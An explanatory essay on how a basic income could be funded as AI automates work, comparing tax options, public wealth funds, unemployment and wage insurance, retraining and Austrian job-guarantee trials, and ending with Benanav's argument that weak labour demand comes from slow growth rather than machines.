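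Suppose a firm replaces an employee who earns $60,000 a year with software that costs $30,000 a year. The government had been collecting about $9,000 in payroll taxes and $5,000 in income tax on that salary. The firm's profit rises by about $35,000, including the payroll tax it no longer pays, and it owes 21% of that, or about $7,000, in corporate tax. The government also collects something from the company that sells the software, but it has lost about half the revenue it got from the job and may now have an unemployed person to support. If competition forces the firm to cut its prices, the extra profit and the tax on it disappear.

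Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* that generous deductions for hardware and software depreciation also reduce the tax on automated work.

Automation could reduce the tax revenue available to fund a basic income. In Wossnig's simulation, the labour share settles at about 40% instead of 60% if no new human tasks appear. With output and tax rates unchanged, revenue from taxes on labour would fall by a third, a loss equal to 25% of all federal revenue. Revenue from taxes on capital, now about a fifth of the total, would grow by half and recover 10 of those 25 points. Federal revenue would still fall by 15%, not counting the cost of a basic income, and output would have to grow by about 18% to make up that loss.

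If automation keeps shrinking labour's share of output, raising the tax rate on wages only helps for a while. A 30% tax on wages collects 18% of output when the labour share is 60%, but 3% when it is 10%. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, prove more generally that the most a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, falls to zero as capital's share approaches 100%.

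### What else the government could tax

| Source of money | What it takes a share of | Who bears it | Can it move abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax | Wages, and investment income when people receive it | Mainly people with high earnings | Rarely |
| Value added tax | What households spend | Everyone who spends, including people living on savings | Hardly at all |
| Tax on capital income | Profits, dividends and capital gains | Owners, and workers too if investment falls | Easily, in the case of software and patents |
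| Robot or compute tax | Machines and AI chips | Firms that use them, then their customers | Yes, firms can build elsewhere |
| Token tax | Use of AI models | Users of AI | Not easily, if the tax applies where the user lives |
| Land tax | The value of land | Landowners | No |
| Public wealth fund | Shares in companies | Existing shareholders | Partly, if companies change country |

An income tax can reach the owners of AI companies, but the American one leaves much of their gain untaxed. It taxes a rise in the value of shares only when the owner sells, and heirs never pay income tax on the rise that occurred before they inherited the shares. Raising the capital gains tax, as Amodei suggests, would not solve this problem unless Congress also changed those rules.

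#### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood think taxes on consumption should become the main source of revenue as labour's share of income falls. The usual form is a value added tax (VAT). Each firm in the supply chain collects the tax on the value it adds to a product, and consumers end up paying it.

A consumption tax doesn't discourage saving if its rate stays the same. With a 25% tax, a person with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods today, or earn 5% interest and buy $84 worth next year, which is still 5% more. The tax also falls on existing wealth, because a millionaire's savings now buy a fifth less. For these reasons, Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing capital. Companies also can't easily avoid it by moving profits abroad, because their customers don't move.

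A value-added tax (VAT) alone couldn't fund a basic income of $1,000 a month. Americans spend about $21 trillion a year, and European VATs typically apply to around half of consumer spending. A 20% tax on half of American spending would raise about $2 trillion a year, enough for about $500 a month per person.

Combined with an equal payment to everyone, this tax would help the poor, although consumption taxes have a reputation for hurting them because they spend most of what they earn. A person who spent $25,000 a year would pay about $2,500 and receive $6,000, while a person who spent $200,000 would pay about $20,000 and receive the same $6,000. Pensioners who live on savings would do worse than workers on the same income, because they already paid income tax when they earned the money.

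A consumption tax also misses profits that owners never spend on consumption. If AI companies put nearly all their profits into more data centres, little of that money would be taxed. Korinek and Lockwood consider an extreme case in which AI systems run companies themselves and absorb most of the economy's resources. The government would then have to tax their capital directly. They compare setting this tax to deciding how much of a growing forest to cut each year, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at about 4%.

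#### Taxing capital

Capital income is the obvious replacement for wages as a source of funding, because it grows when the labour share falls. With a labour share of 60%, capital receives 40% of output, so a basic income costing 13% of output would take about a third of capital's income. The true fraction is higher, because some of that income only replaces worn-out machines and buildings. With a labour share of 20%, the same basic income would take about a sixth. A full basic income funded by capital is therefore implausible today but would be much more affordable in a highly automated economy.

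The main risk of taxing capital to fund a basic income is that the capital moves abroad. In *Universal Basic Income: Still a Utopian Response to AI*, Jimmy Jean (2026), chief economist at the Canadian financial group Desjardins, argues that governments have taxed labour heavily because it is the least mobile factor of production. A company that replaced its staff with AI could book its profits in a low-tax country. Rich countries agreed on a 15% minimum tax for multinationals, but Jean says the rate is well below what a basic income would need and the tax has many exceptions. International agreement could take decades. For comparison, carbon pricing still covers only a quarter of the world's emissions, although Finland introduced the first carbon tax in 1990.

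Countries without leading AI companies would find a basic income harder to fund, because they may have little AI capital to tax. In Wossnig's model, foreigners come to own about 70% of the capital stock, and almost all of it if the profits from AI grow as automation spreads. Growiec and colleagues note that foreign ownership can reduce inequality within a country, because the largest incomes go abroad, but it also leaves residents poorer.

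A government can reduce the risk by taxing companies according to their sales in the country, wherever they hold their patents. Growiec and colleagues discuss a proposal to set companies' contributions to a public fund this way. A company could avoid paying only by giving up its customers there, which few would do in a market as large as the United States.

Land can't move, and taxing its value doesn't reduce its supply. But Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources, including land, earn less than 5% of income. Even a 100% tax on that income would pay for less than half of the basic income.

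#### Robots, chips and tokens

A tax on robots needs a definition of a robot. A warehouse arm probably counts, but it is less clear whether a spreadsheet does, even though spreadsheets also replaced clerks. Syed and colleagues propose instead to record what each machine does, estimate how much of a firm's output it produced, and charge more when it displaces workers than when it helps them. This would again require proving which job losses a machine caused, which a basic income avoids, and firms would have a reason to claim that their software helps workers rather than displacing them.

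Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxes on robots and computing power for now, because these taxes fall on investment. They compare taxing computing power to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council of Anthropic, which would pay such a tax, though their argument is standard in public finance. Some economists want a robot tax because it would slow automation, and *The AI Layoff Trap* finds that a proportional tax on profits wouldn't slow it.

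They are more favourable to taxes on tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process and AI companies charge for. A token tax on consumers' use of chatbots works like a VAT, but a tax on business use is worse because it builds up along the supply chain. If a parts maker, a carmaker and a dealer all use AI, the price of the car includes the tax three times.

Growiec and colleagues expect token taxes to lose their importance. In their model, output requires both physical capital, such as chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. Neither is much use without the other, so whichever is scarcer earns most of the income. Once AI can do all the thinking and anyone with hardware can run another copy, thinking becomes abundant and most of the income goes to the owners of the hardware.

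In a simple version of their equation, hardware and thinking each start with half of the income. If thinking grows 20-fold and hardware only doubles, hardware's share rises to 91%. Income from thinking falls by about a third, even though total output more than triples. If some tasks still need people, the scarce human work earns the income instead, and AI software's share still shrinks.

The prediction depends on AI software being cheap to copy and use. If two or three companies owned all the best models and kept their prices high, the software would keep earning a large share of output, and a token tax would still raise money. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave monopoly power out of their framework. They also say that AI's share of output may rise sharply before it falls, so a token tax could be useful for some years.

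Selling permits is another way to tax hardware. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan in which the state limits the total number of robots and AI chips, auctions the right to build them and gives everyone an equal share of the revenue. Companies pay before they build, which leaves them fewer chances to avoid the tax. But the permits raise the cost of new hardware, so they have the same effect on investment as a compute tax.

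### Keeping the payment in step with the economy

A basic income fixed in dollars would lose value quickly. At the current inflation rate of 3.7%, $1,000 a month would buy 30% less after ten years. Linking the payment to prices would prevent this, but people living on it would still fall behind everyone else if AI made the economy grow faster. If average income doubled every decade, a payment that began at 20% of average income would fall to 10% after ten years and 2.5% after thirty.

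If the payment were linked to wages, as a person's initial Social Security pension is in the United States, it would fall along with wages in an automated economy. Growiec and colleagues therefore recommend linking it to output or, if AI can do all the work, to capital income. The simplest way is to tax capital income at a fixed rate and divide the revenue equally. If capital income doubled, the payment would double.

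Profits fall in recessions, when people most need a steady income, but a reserve fund could smooth the payments. Growiec and colleagues expect a political obstacle as well, with the owners of capital lobbying for a payment that grows more slowly than their profits.

### Does an equal payment reduce inequality?

Growiec and colleagues claim that a basic income doesn't affect inequality on its own, and that any effect depends on how the government funds it. They reason that adding the same amount to every income doesn't change the gaps between incomes. The variance of incomes, which is the average squared distance from the mean, depends only on those gaps, so it doesn't change either.

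Whether the claim is right depends on the measure. The table compares two people, one with an income of $20,000 and one with an income of $100,000. The government first pays them $12,000 each without raising taxes, and then funds the payments with a 20% tax on their incomes. The Gini coefficient is zero when everyone has the same income and rises with inequality.

| | Before | Payment only | Payment and 20% tax |
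|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer person's income | $20,000 | $32,000 | $28,000 |
| Richer person's income | $100,000 | $112,000 | $92,000 |
| Gap in dollars | $80,000 | $80,000 | $64,000 |
| Richer income divided by poorer | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Variance after dividing incomes by the average | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The payment alone leaves the income gap, and therefore the plain variance, unchanged, but it lowers every other measure. Growiec and colleagues mention in a footnote that the Gini coefficient would change slightly. But their formula divides each income by the average before taking the variance. An equal payment raises the average, so their measure falls by about 30% in this example. Their claim of no change is true of the plain variance but not of the measure they use in the rest of the paper.

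How a basic income is funded matters, because a government cannot give each person $12,000 without taking the money from somewhere. If it taxed everyone $12,000 to pay for the scheme, every income would return to where it started and inequality would not change.

### Owning a share instead of receiving cash

Growiec and colleagues point out that universal basic capital reduces inequality in wealth as well as income, while a basic income funded by a capital tax redistributes some of the income from capital without changing who owns it. Income from shares also grows with profits without any indexing rule.

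People must not be able to sell their shares, or poor people would sell first and ownership would become concentrated again. This happened in Russia in the 1990s, when many citizens quickly sold the vouchers the government had given them for buying shares in state companies. Basic capital is also riskier than cash. If the value of AI companies collapsed, a family that relied on their profits would lose income, whereas a government can fund a cash payment from many taxes.

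Korinek and Lockwood see this risk as an advantage if a government distributes shares early. The shares will be worth little if AI falls short of expectations and a lot if it takes over most work, which is when people will need the money most.

The shares could belong to a public wealth fund instead of individuals. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes such a fund and a shift of taxes towards capital, but doesn't explain how to fill the fund. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, recalls that Altman once suggested taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. The fund would own about 22% of each company after ten years and 40% after twenty. Shareholders would bear the cost as their stakes shrank, and Gardels notes that the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of all shares.

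Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time tax of half the stock of AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. A public fund would hold the stock and could pay out 5% of its value each year. Sanders estimates that each person would initially receive about $1,000 a year, which implies a fund of about $6.8 trillion and AI companies worth about twice as much. The bill includes rules to stop companies from moving offshore. The Republican Congress is unlikely to pass the bill.

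The fund might not be able to pay even this much. It couldn't sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends. Large American companies typically pay out little more than 1% of their market value in dividends each year, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms don't make a profit yet.

OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5% stakes in AI companies. If a 50% stake in these companies would pay each person $1,000 a year, a 5% stake would pay about $100. A fund that paid out 5% of its value each year would need about $82 trillion to pay everyone $1,000 a month, which is more than the US stock market was worth at the start of 2026. For now, public ownership can add to a basic income but can't replace the taxes that would fund one.

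A public stake could also make the government reluctant to regulate the companies it partly owned. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. Sanders's bill would ban the fund from bailing out AI companies. It would also give the public voting shares, and Sanders wants the fund's board to use them to block decisions that could cause widespread job losses.

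Universal basic compute, which Altman now prefers to fixed cash payments, is another form of ownership. Everyone would get a share of the computing power that runs a future model, GPT-7. They could use their share, resell it or donate it to cancer research, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*.

If hardware becomes the bottleneck, as Growiec and colleagues predict, a share of computing power could become very valuable. But most people would have to sell their share to pay rent, so their income would depend on its price. For a slice of GPT-7, that would be whatever OpenAI's customers were willing to pay. The price of computing has fallen for decades, so a fixed amount would probably lose value, while a fixed percentage of all computing power would be safer. Weeks also worries, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety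 net*, that such schemes would make people dependent on companies instead of giving them rights as citizens.

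## Would another policy serve displaced workers better?

Unemployment insurance and wage insurance would serve most people who lose a job today better than a basic income of $12,000 would. They can replace more of a lost wage, and they cost far less because they pay only people who have lost income. The basic income does better once someone has been out of work for more than about a year. These people may gain most from a guaranteed job, though the best recent evidence for this comes from two Austrian programmes.

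### One lost job under three policies

Suppose a worker loses a job that paid $60,000 a year. The table shows the worker's total income over the next two years in three cases: a new job after six months at the old pay, a new job after six months at $40,000, and no new job.

The basic income pays $12,000 a year, funded by a 20% tax on earnings. Unemployment insurance pays $500 a week for 26 weeks, roughly the average American payment and the usual time limit. Wage insurance pays people who take a lower-paid job part of the difference in pay. The version here copies one that the United States ran for workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade. It covered half the gap between old and new pay for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. The table leaves out existing taxes and the much smaller new ones that would fund the two insurance schemes.

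| Income over two years | Back at $60,000 | Back at $40,000 | No new job |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | $90,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| Basic income | $96,000 | $72,000 | $24,000 |
| Unemployment insurance | $103,000 | $73,000 | $13,000 |
| Wage insurance | $90,000 | $70,000 | $0 |
| Both kinds of insurance | $103,000 | $83,000 | $13,000 |

In the six months without work, when the money matters most, the basic income pays $6,000 and unemployment insurance pays $13,000. Once the worker is earning $60,000 again, the tax cancels the basic income. For a worker who has to accept lower pay, the two kinds of insurance together are worth $11,000 more than the basic income.

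If a displaced worker doesn't find a job, the basic income will have paid more in total than unemployment insurance after 13 months, and it continues. A government could delay that point by paying unemployment benefits for longer. A year of benefits at the same rate would come to $26,000, slightly more than two years of basic income. But the government couldn't delay it indefinitely without turning the insurance into a permanent income.

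### Longer and wider unemployment insurance

American unemployment insurance often falls short of the example. Florida has long paid at most $275 a week, for as little as 12 weeks when unemployment is low, or $3,300 in all. The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards wants a new national programme instead. In *AI anxiety won't be eased by universal basic income* (2026), she also argues that people fear losing a good job partly because the alternatives are so bad. The top tenth of American workers earn about $250,000 a year on average and everyone else about $45,000, often without sick pay or a pension. Higher labour standards and free childcare would make losing a good job less harmful. This is a good argument as long as displaced workers can find other jobs.

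Cost is the smaller obstacle to expanding unemployment insurance. Tripling federal spending on it would cost another $70 billion a year, about a twentieth of the net cost of a $12,000 basic income.

Unemployment benefits are usually criticized for making people search less hard for work, an effect that is real but seems modest. In Germany, Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender estimated that each extra month of benefits lengthened the average spell out of work by about three days. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a Google DeepMind review by Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026), reports from American state-level data that more generous benefits reduce the effect of unemployment on suicide risk. It also reports that plant closures raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones, who have stronger safety nets but also different attitudes to work.

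Longer unemployment benefits suit a temporary shock, and extending eligibility to new graduates suits a situation where firms stop hiring beginners. Insurance can also be followed by a minimum income, as in Austria, where eligible workers generally receive 55% of their previous net income for 20 weeks, or for up to a year if they are over 50 and have worked long enough. After that they can claim means-tested assistance with no time limit.

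### Wage insurance, subsidies and tax credits

Wage insurance makes a worse-paid job easier to accept, so it should get people back to work sooner. Tawil cites research showing that it raised the long-term earnings of workers displaced by trade. Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared workers on either side of the eligibility age of 50. They found that those who qualified returned to work faster, and that the scheme paid for itself through higher tax receipts and lower benefit claims. It suits people whose old occupation is shrinking while other occupations are hiring. It doesn't help someone who keeps their job but earns less, or a young person with no previous wage to insure.

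A wage subsidy pays the employer part of the cost of hiring someone. The earned income tax credit tops up the worker's own pay, and it reaches people whose wages have fallen whether or not they lost a job. But the American credit goes mainly to parents. Workers without children get less than $700 a year, and nothing if they earn more than about $20,000, so the displaced worker in the example would receive nothing at $40,000.

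Wage subsidies can keep a person competitive with a machine. If a worker costs $30,000 a year and a machine that does the same job costs $26,000, a subsidy of $5,000 saves the job. Subsidies protect jobs best where the machine is only slightly cheaper. If the machine's cost drops to $2,000, the subsidy has to cover nearly the whole wage. A basic income may make workers less competitive with machines by pushing up wages.

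A tax credit also lets employers offer lower wages, because the government adds to workers' pay and they lose that money if they quit. The Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy and the Edinburgh social policy researcher Lukas Lehner make this point in *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), a brief for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity. They think an unconditional payment, which workers keep if they quit, has the opposite effect.

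### Retraining

Retraining has had mixed results. Trade Adjustment Assistance let displaced Americans train for a new occupation while receiving benefits. Benjamin Hyman estimated that the program raised their total earnings over ten years by about $50,000, but that the yearly gain had fallen to zero by the end. Tawil attributes this decline partly to the new skills becoming obsolete too.

Technical and health courses tend to raise pay, while courses in sales, services or social science probably don't. A displaced programmer could therefore retrain as a nurse with some confidence. But technical occupations are among the most exposed to AI, so a shop worker who retrains as a programmer might be displaced again.

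In a large French experiment, Crépon and colleagues found that job counselling helped the people who received it partly at the expense of those who didn't. When jobs are scarce, coaching people to apply for them mostly changes who gets them. Retraining and job counselling are therefore useful when a temporary shock hits particular occupations, but of little use if total demand for workers has fallen permanently.

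### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

These policies either replace income or help people compete for existing jobs, while a job guarantee creates new ones. Its most careful test in a rich country took place in Gramatneusiedl, a small Austrian municipality that includes the old factory settlement of Marienthal.

When Marienthal's only factory closed in the Great Depression, most residents lost their jobs, and Marie Jahoda and her colleagues described in 1933 how the community sank into apathy. Jahoda later argued that, besides a wage, a job gives people a structure for their day, regular activity, social contact, a shared purpose and a recognised place in society. Psychologists call these the latent benefits of work.

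From October 2020 to March 2024, the regional employment service offered a job to every resident who had been unemployed for at least nine months. After about eight weeks of preparation, participants could take a job with an ordinary employer, and the service covered all of the labour costs for three months and two-thirds for the next nine. Those who didn't find one could join a new social enterprise at the wage set by collective bargaining, around €1,500 a month. They repaired furniture, looked after public gardens, helped elderly neighbours and refurbished the local museum. One participant was assigned to document the history of Marienthal, according to UKRI's *Helping long-term unemployed people back into work*.

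Everyone who was offered a job took it, although nobody had to and anyone who refused would have kept their unemployment benefits. Of the 112 people who became eligible, 45 worked at the social enterprise, 22 in subsidised jobs elsewhere and 13 in unsubsidised jobs.

Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, evaluated the programme in three ways. They sorted the first 62 participants into similar pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to start four months before the other. They compared the municipality with a weighted mix of similar towns. They also surveyed long-term unemployed people in three of those towns, because the later starters already knew they would get a job.

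| Outcome in February 2021 | Started early | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of days in work since October | 53% | 6% |
| Monthly income | €1,280 | €888 |
| Well-being, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Latent benefits and freedom from money worries, from 0 to 1 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

Anxiety, depression and physical health didn't change significantly. Only about 40 people answered most of the survey questions, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. But the gains in income and in the benefits of work were still there a year later when compared with other towns.

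Over the three and a half years, participants spent an average of 771 days in work, compared with 216 for similar people elsewhere. Subsidised jobs account for 518 of the 555 extra days. Long-term unemployment in the area fell by about 1.5 percentage points, to below 1% of working-age people. Total unemployment fell by about one percentage point, but this could be due to chance, because around three in ten of the comparison towns did at least as well against their own benchmarks.

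The job guarantee doesn't seem to have led people to put off finding work, since those in their first nine months of unemployment found jobs faster than their counterparts in the comparison towns. Short-term unemployment would have risen if guaranteed jobs had pushed out ordinary ones, but it didn't. The study could have detected the loss of one ordinary job for every guaranteed job, but it might have missed a smaller loss.

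Estimates of the programme's cost-effectiveness have fallen over time. A briefing from INET Oxford forecast a yearly cost of €29,841 per person, about what a year of unemployment costs Austria, and called this "zero net costs". Kasy and Lehner's 2025 paper estimated that, up to the end of 2022, the programme cost €388 a month more per participant than the usual support and raised participants' income by €390. The version a journal accepted in 2026, also titled *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, puts the cost at €237 a month and the income gain at €102. On the latest figures, the programme is an expensive way to raise incomes, and the case for it depends on the jobs' other benefits to participants.

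### A larger Austrian programme

Marienthal's organisers didn't expect many participants to move into ordinary jobs, but an earlier national scheme, Aktion 20,000, did aim for that. It gave long-term unemployed people aged 50 and over a fully subsidised job, mostly in public or non-profit organisations, for up to two years. A new government stopped taking applicants after six months. In *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers*, Ahammer, Halla and colleagues (2025) used the age limit to compare people just old enough to qualify with people just too young.

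Two years after the subsidies ended, participants were 43 percentage points more likely to have an ordinary, unsubsidised job, and about half of those had stayed with the same employer. Within four years the government had recovered about 68% of the direct costs. Jobs lasting longer than about 16 months did no more good than shorter ones. These results are far better than the general record of subsidised employment. In the large meta-analysis that Ahammer and colleagues cite, the benefits of subsidised private jobs grew over time, but subsidised public jobs did little at any point. The kind of work is probably one reason. A Stockholm programme helped people when it placed them in regular workplaces, but failed when it created jobs such as picking litter or clearing snow.

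Austria is trying again with Aktion 55plus, which provides 5,000 jobs at collectively agreed pay, according to APA-OTS's *Arbeitskräftemangel und Langzeitarbeitslosigkeit* (2026).

Aktion 20,000 worked because employers were willing to keep or hire people who had shown they could work. A job guarantee therefore suits people who are out of work because of a temporary shock. If demand for labour had fallen permanently, participants would have no other jobs to move on to, and the state would have to invent work for a large part of the population. If machines could do that work better, the guarantee would amount to a basic income with an attendance requirement. The nearest example is the Gulf states, where most citizens with jobs worked for the government in 2001. Chan and colleagues report that these workers were happier than those in the private sector. They also report that young people stayed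 unemployed while they waited for a government post, and that the model came under strain when oil prices fell.

### Did the work help, or the money?

The Marienthal experiment can't quite show that people need work and not only cash, as supporters of job guarantees claim, because participants received a job and an extra €392 a month together, and nobody received the money alone. The index of work's benefits also includes money worries, which improved more than any other part. Social recognition clearly rose too, and the rise in activity was nearly as clear. The gains in time structure, shared purpose and social contact could be due to chance. The 2025 results don't fully support the description in Kasy and Lehner's brief of large improvements in all five latent benefits.

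In an experiment, Hussam and colleagues gave some Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh paid work and others the same kind of payment without work. The work improved their mental well-being much more than the cash did, and about two-thirds of those with jobs said they would carry on for a while without pay. Most people in the camp had almost nothing else to do, so the result may exaggerate what a job adds to the life of a displaced office worker. Still, it suggests that work has benefits beyond the money.

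Some evidence favors cash over a guaranteed job. Chan and colleagues describe an Australian study of unemployed people in which financial strain predicted low well-being better than the loss of any latent benefit of work, such as routine or social contact. The German trial of basic income also improved recipients' mental health without giving them jobs, although it left out the long-term unemployed. Kasy and Lehner conclude that cash gives freedom to people who already have a place in the world of work, while a guaranteed job restores that place to people who have lost it. This is plausible, but no one has offered both policies to the same group.

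### Losing a job and choosing to leave one

People seem much more likely to be content without a job if they chose to stop working. In Denmark, a country with generous benefits, workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed were 79% more likely to die in that year than similar workers, and still 11% more likely 20 years later. Yet in a study of American retirees, about 70% felt much the same after retiring, about a quarter felt worse at first but recovered, and the rest felt better. The 20% to 30% of workers who feel they were forced to retire fare much worse than those who chose to.

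A cash-trial recipient who leaves a warehouse job to spend more time with a child resembles a voluntary retiree, so the harm unemployment does is not a good argument against letting people work less. But the comparison doesn't apply to a displaced 40-year-old, who didn't choose to stop working.

The strongest evidence that paid work isn't the only source of status comes from people who "retire from unemployment". In a German study, unemployed people became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age and were classed as pensioners instead of jobless, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. Unemployment also hurts less when a partner or many neighbours are out of work too. The shame might therefore fade if most people lost their jobs permanently, and a payment that everyone receives carries no stigma of its own. If AI displaces only some people,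 however, the shame may persist, because their neighbours will still have jobs and expect others to work.

Other activities can provide some of the benefits of a job. Older people who volunteer for as little as an hour or two a week report better health and more purpose, though healthier people may also be more likely to volunteer. But between 85% and 89% of lottery winners keep working, which suggests that many people want a job even when they don't need one.

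Chan and colleagues call basic income "valuable but highly insufficient". That judgement goes further than their evidence, because they deliberately excluded studies of basic income. They do show that replacing a lost wage does not address other losses.

### A basic income with conditions

In *A World Without Work* (2020), the British economist Daniel Susskind proposes a conditional basic income. He expects machines to gradually leave too little paid work for everyone who wants it, and accepts that the state will have to share out income. But he thinks a payment with no duties would undermine solidarity, because people support one another more readily when they believe that everyone contributes. Under his proposal, each community would decide who belongs to it, and members without a job would have to contribute in some other way, for example by caring for others, teaching or making art.

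Susskind's conditional basic income is close to Atkinson's participation income, but Susskind designed it for a world where paid work is scarce and looking for a job has little purpose. Both schemes have the same practical weakness, since somebody has to decide whether an activity such as painting counts as a contribution.

Kasy and Lehner's more basic objection is that a condition can only take options away from recipients, so it can't make them better off by their own judgment. Anyone who wants to volunteer can do so without being told to. In Marienthal, where refusing carried no penalty, everyone still accepted the offer. Susskind could reply that his condition is meant to keep taxpayers willing to pay, but no trial has tested whether voters would support a payment for longer if it came with duties.

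## Is weak demand for labour due to machines or to slow growth?

The policies compared so far all rest on the premise that machines make jobs scarce. Aaron Benanav, a social scientist at Cornell University, blames slow economic growth instead. He argued this in two 2019 essays and in the book *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), and concluded that a basic income would share out income without fixing the cause of the scarcity. His account explains the loss of factory jobs between the 1970s and the 2010s well. It fits the United States since 2019 less well, because productivity growth there has sped up. AI could undermine the account completely.

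### The arithmetic of output and hours

An economy's output equals the hours people work multiplied by labour productivity, which is output per hour. When growth rates are small, growth in hours therefore almost exactly equals growth in output minus growth in productivity. If output grows by 3% a year and productivity by 2%, employers need about 1% more hours each year.

Starting from an economy where work is expanding, hours can stall because productivity speeds up or because output slows down:

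| Case | Output growth per year | Productivity growth per year | Growth in hours per year | Rise in total output over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work expands | 4% | 3% | 1% | 119% |
| Productivity races ahead | 4% | 4% | 0% | 119% |
| Output crawls | 1% | 1% | 0% | 22% |

Finding work would be equally hard whether machines or slow growth had weakened demand for labour, but a basic income would be much easier to pay for if machines were the cause and productivity was growing quickly. A basic income of $12,000 a year would require a net transfer of about 5% of American output. At 4% growth, the economy would add that much in a little over a year, so nobody's income would have to fall for long, whereas at 1% growth it would take almost five years.

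### Benanav's argument

If machines were replacing workers quickly, output per hour should be rising quickly, and Benanav points out that it hasn't been. French factories raised productivity by 5.2% a year between 1950 and 1973 but only 2.7% a year between 2001 and 2017. They still shed workers because their output growth fell even further. The French figures come from Benanav's essays, and the others from his book as reproduced on Anagora, a site of reading notes. The job figures don't always equal output growth minus productivity growth. Rounding explains most of the small gaps, and the larger one for postwar Japan arises because the subtraction is only approximate when growth is that fast.

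| Manufacturing, growth per year | Output | Productivity | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1950–73 | 5.9% | 5.2% | +0.7% |
| France, 2001–17 | 0.9% | 2.7% | −1.7% |
| Germany, 1950–73 | 7.6% | 5.7% | +1.8% |
| Germany, 2001–17 | 2.0% | 2.2% | −0.2% |
| Japan, 1950–73 | 14.9% | 10.1% | +4.3% |
| Japan, 2001–17 | 1.7% | 2.7% | −1.1% |
| United States, 1950–73 | 4.4% | 3.1% | +1.2% |
| United States, 2001–17 | 1.2% | 3.2% | −1.8% |

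The American figures show no slowdown in productivity growth. Benanav objects that US statisticians count a faster computer as if it were several computers. Official productivity in computers and electronics grew by more than 10% a year between 1987 and 2011, compared with about 2% in the rest of manufacturing. Correcting for this way of counting would lower output growth and productivity growth by the same amount, so it wouldn't change the number of lost jobs, but automation would no longer appear nearly as rapid.

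To explain why output slowed, Benanav relies on the historian Robert Brenner, whose *The Economics of Global Turbulence* appeared in 1998. After the Second World War, the United States shared its technology with West Germany and Japan, and by the 1960s their cheaper goods were entering the American market. Imports rose from less than 7% of the US market for manufactured goods in the mid-1960s to 16% in the early 1970s. South Korea, Taiwan and later China built up their own industries, and the world's factories could soon make more than people would buy at the old prices. Prices fell, which reduced the return on each new factory, so firms invested less and output grew more slowly. World manufacturing output grew by 7.1% a year in the 1950s and 1960s, by 3.0% between 1980 and 2007, and by 1.6% from 2008 to 2014.

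Services didn't replace manufacturing as a source of growth. The economist William Baumol observed that it is hard to keep raising the productivity of work such as nursing or cutting hair. As factories employed a smaller share of workers, more people moved into jobs where productivity barely grows, and economic growth slowed further.

Benanav also points out that manufacturing's share of jobs fell less in Germany and Japan than in the United States, although German and Japanese firms have about 60% more industrial robots per factory worker. Between 1970 and 2017 the share fell from 29% to 17% in Germany, from 25% to 15% in Japan and from 22% to 8% in the United States. He thinks robots helped German and Japanese firms take customers from foreign rivals, which protected jobs at home.

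Slow productivity growth does not rule out machines as the cause of weak demand for labour, because average productivity can grow slowly while machines displace many workers. Suppose 50 people work in factories and produce $60 an hour each, and another 50 work in services and produce $30. Over 20 years the factories double their productivity and halve their staff, and the 25 displaced workers move into services. Average productivity rises from $45 to $52.50, which is only 0.8% a year, although machines have eliminated half of the factory jobs. Benanav's best reply is that in most countries productivity growth also slowed within manufacturing, where automation should have been fastest. The "so-so" machines in Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model are another problem for his argument, because they can displace many workers while cutting costs very little.

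### Bad jobs instead of no jobs

Benanav doesn't expect slow growth to cause mass unemployment. Most people can't afford to be out of work for long, so they accept lower pay, fewer hours or less security. Unemployment jumps in each recession, then gradually turns into under-employment during the weak recovery.

*A Low Demand For Labor* (Benanav, 2020) gives evidence of weak demand for labour. Non-standard work, which includes part-time and temporary jobs, rose from 21% to 34% of employment in France between 1985 and 2013, and from 25% to 39% in Germany. In rich countries as a whole, the median wage rose by about 15% after inflation between 1995 and 2013, while output per hour rose by about 31%. In the United States, the median wage rose by 9% and output per hour by 38%.

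Many people choose to work part-time, so the rise in non-standard work overstates the problem. The wage figures are better evidence that workers lost ground, but they don't show that slow growth was the reason. *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, blames deliberate policy choices that weakened workers' bargaining position. Benanav's own figures give this view some support. The share of American private-sector workers in a union fell from nearly 30% in the early 1970s to 6% in 2019. He thinks high unemployment let firms put pressure on their staff, but weaker unions could have let them do so even with strong growth.

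### Why he rejects basic income as the remedy

In an interview with Daniel Finn, *Automation Isn’t the Cause of Unemployment* (2023), Benanav says that the radical case for basic income depends on the truth of the automation story, in which the economy already makes more than enough and people lack only the money to buy it. If output is growing slowly, the problem lies in production. Employers and governments respond to slow growth by holding down wages and cutting public spending, and a large basic income would have to be won against both.

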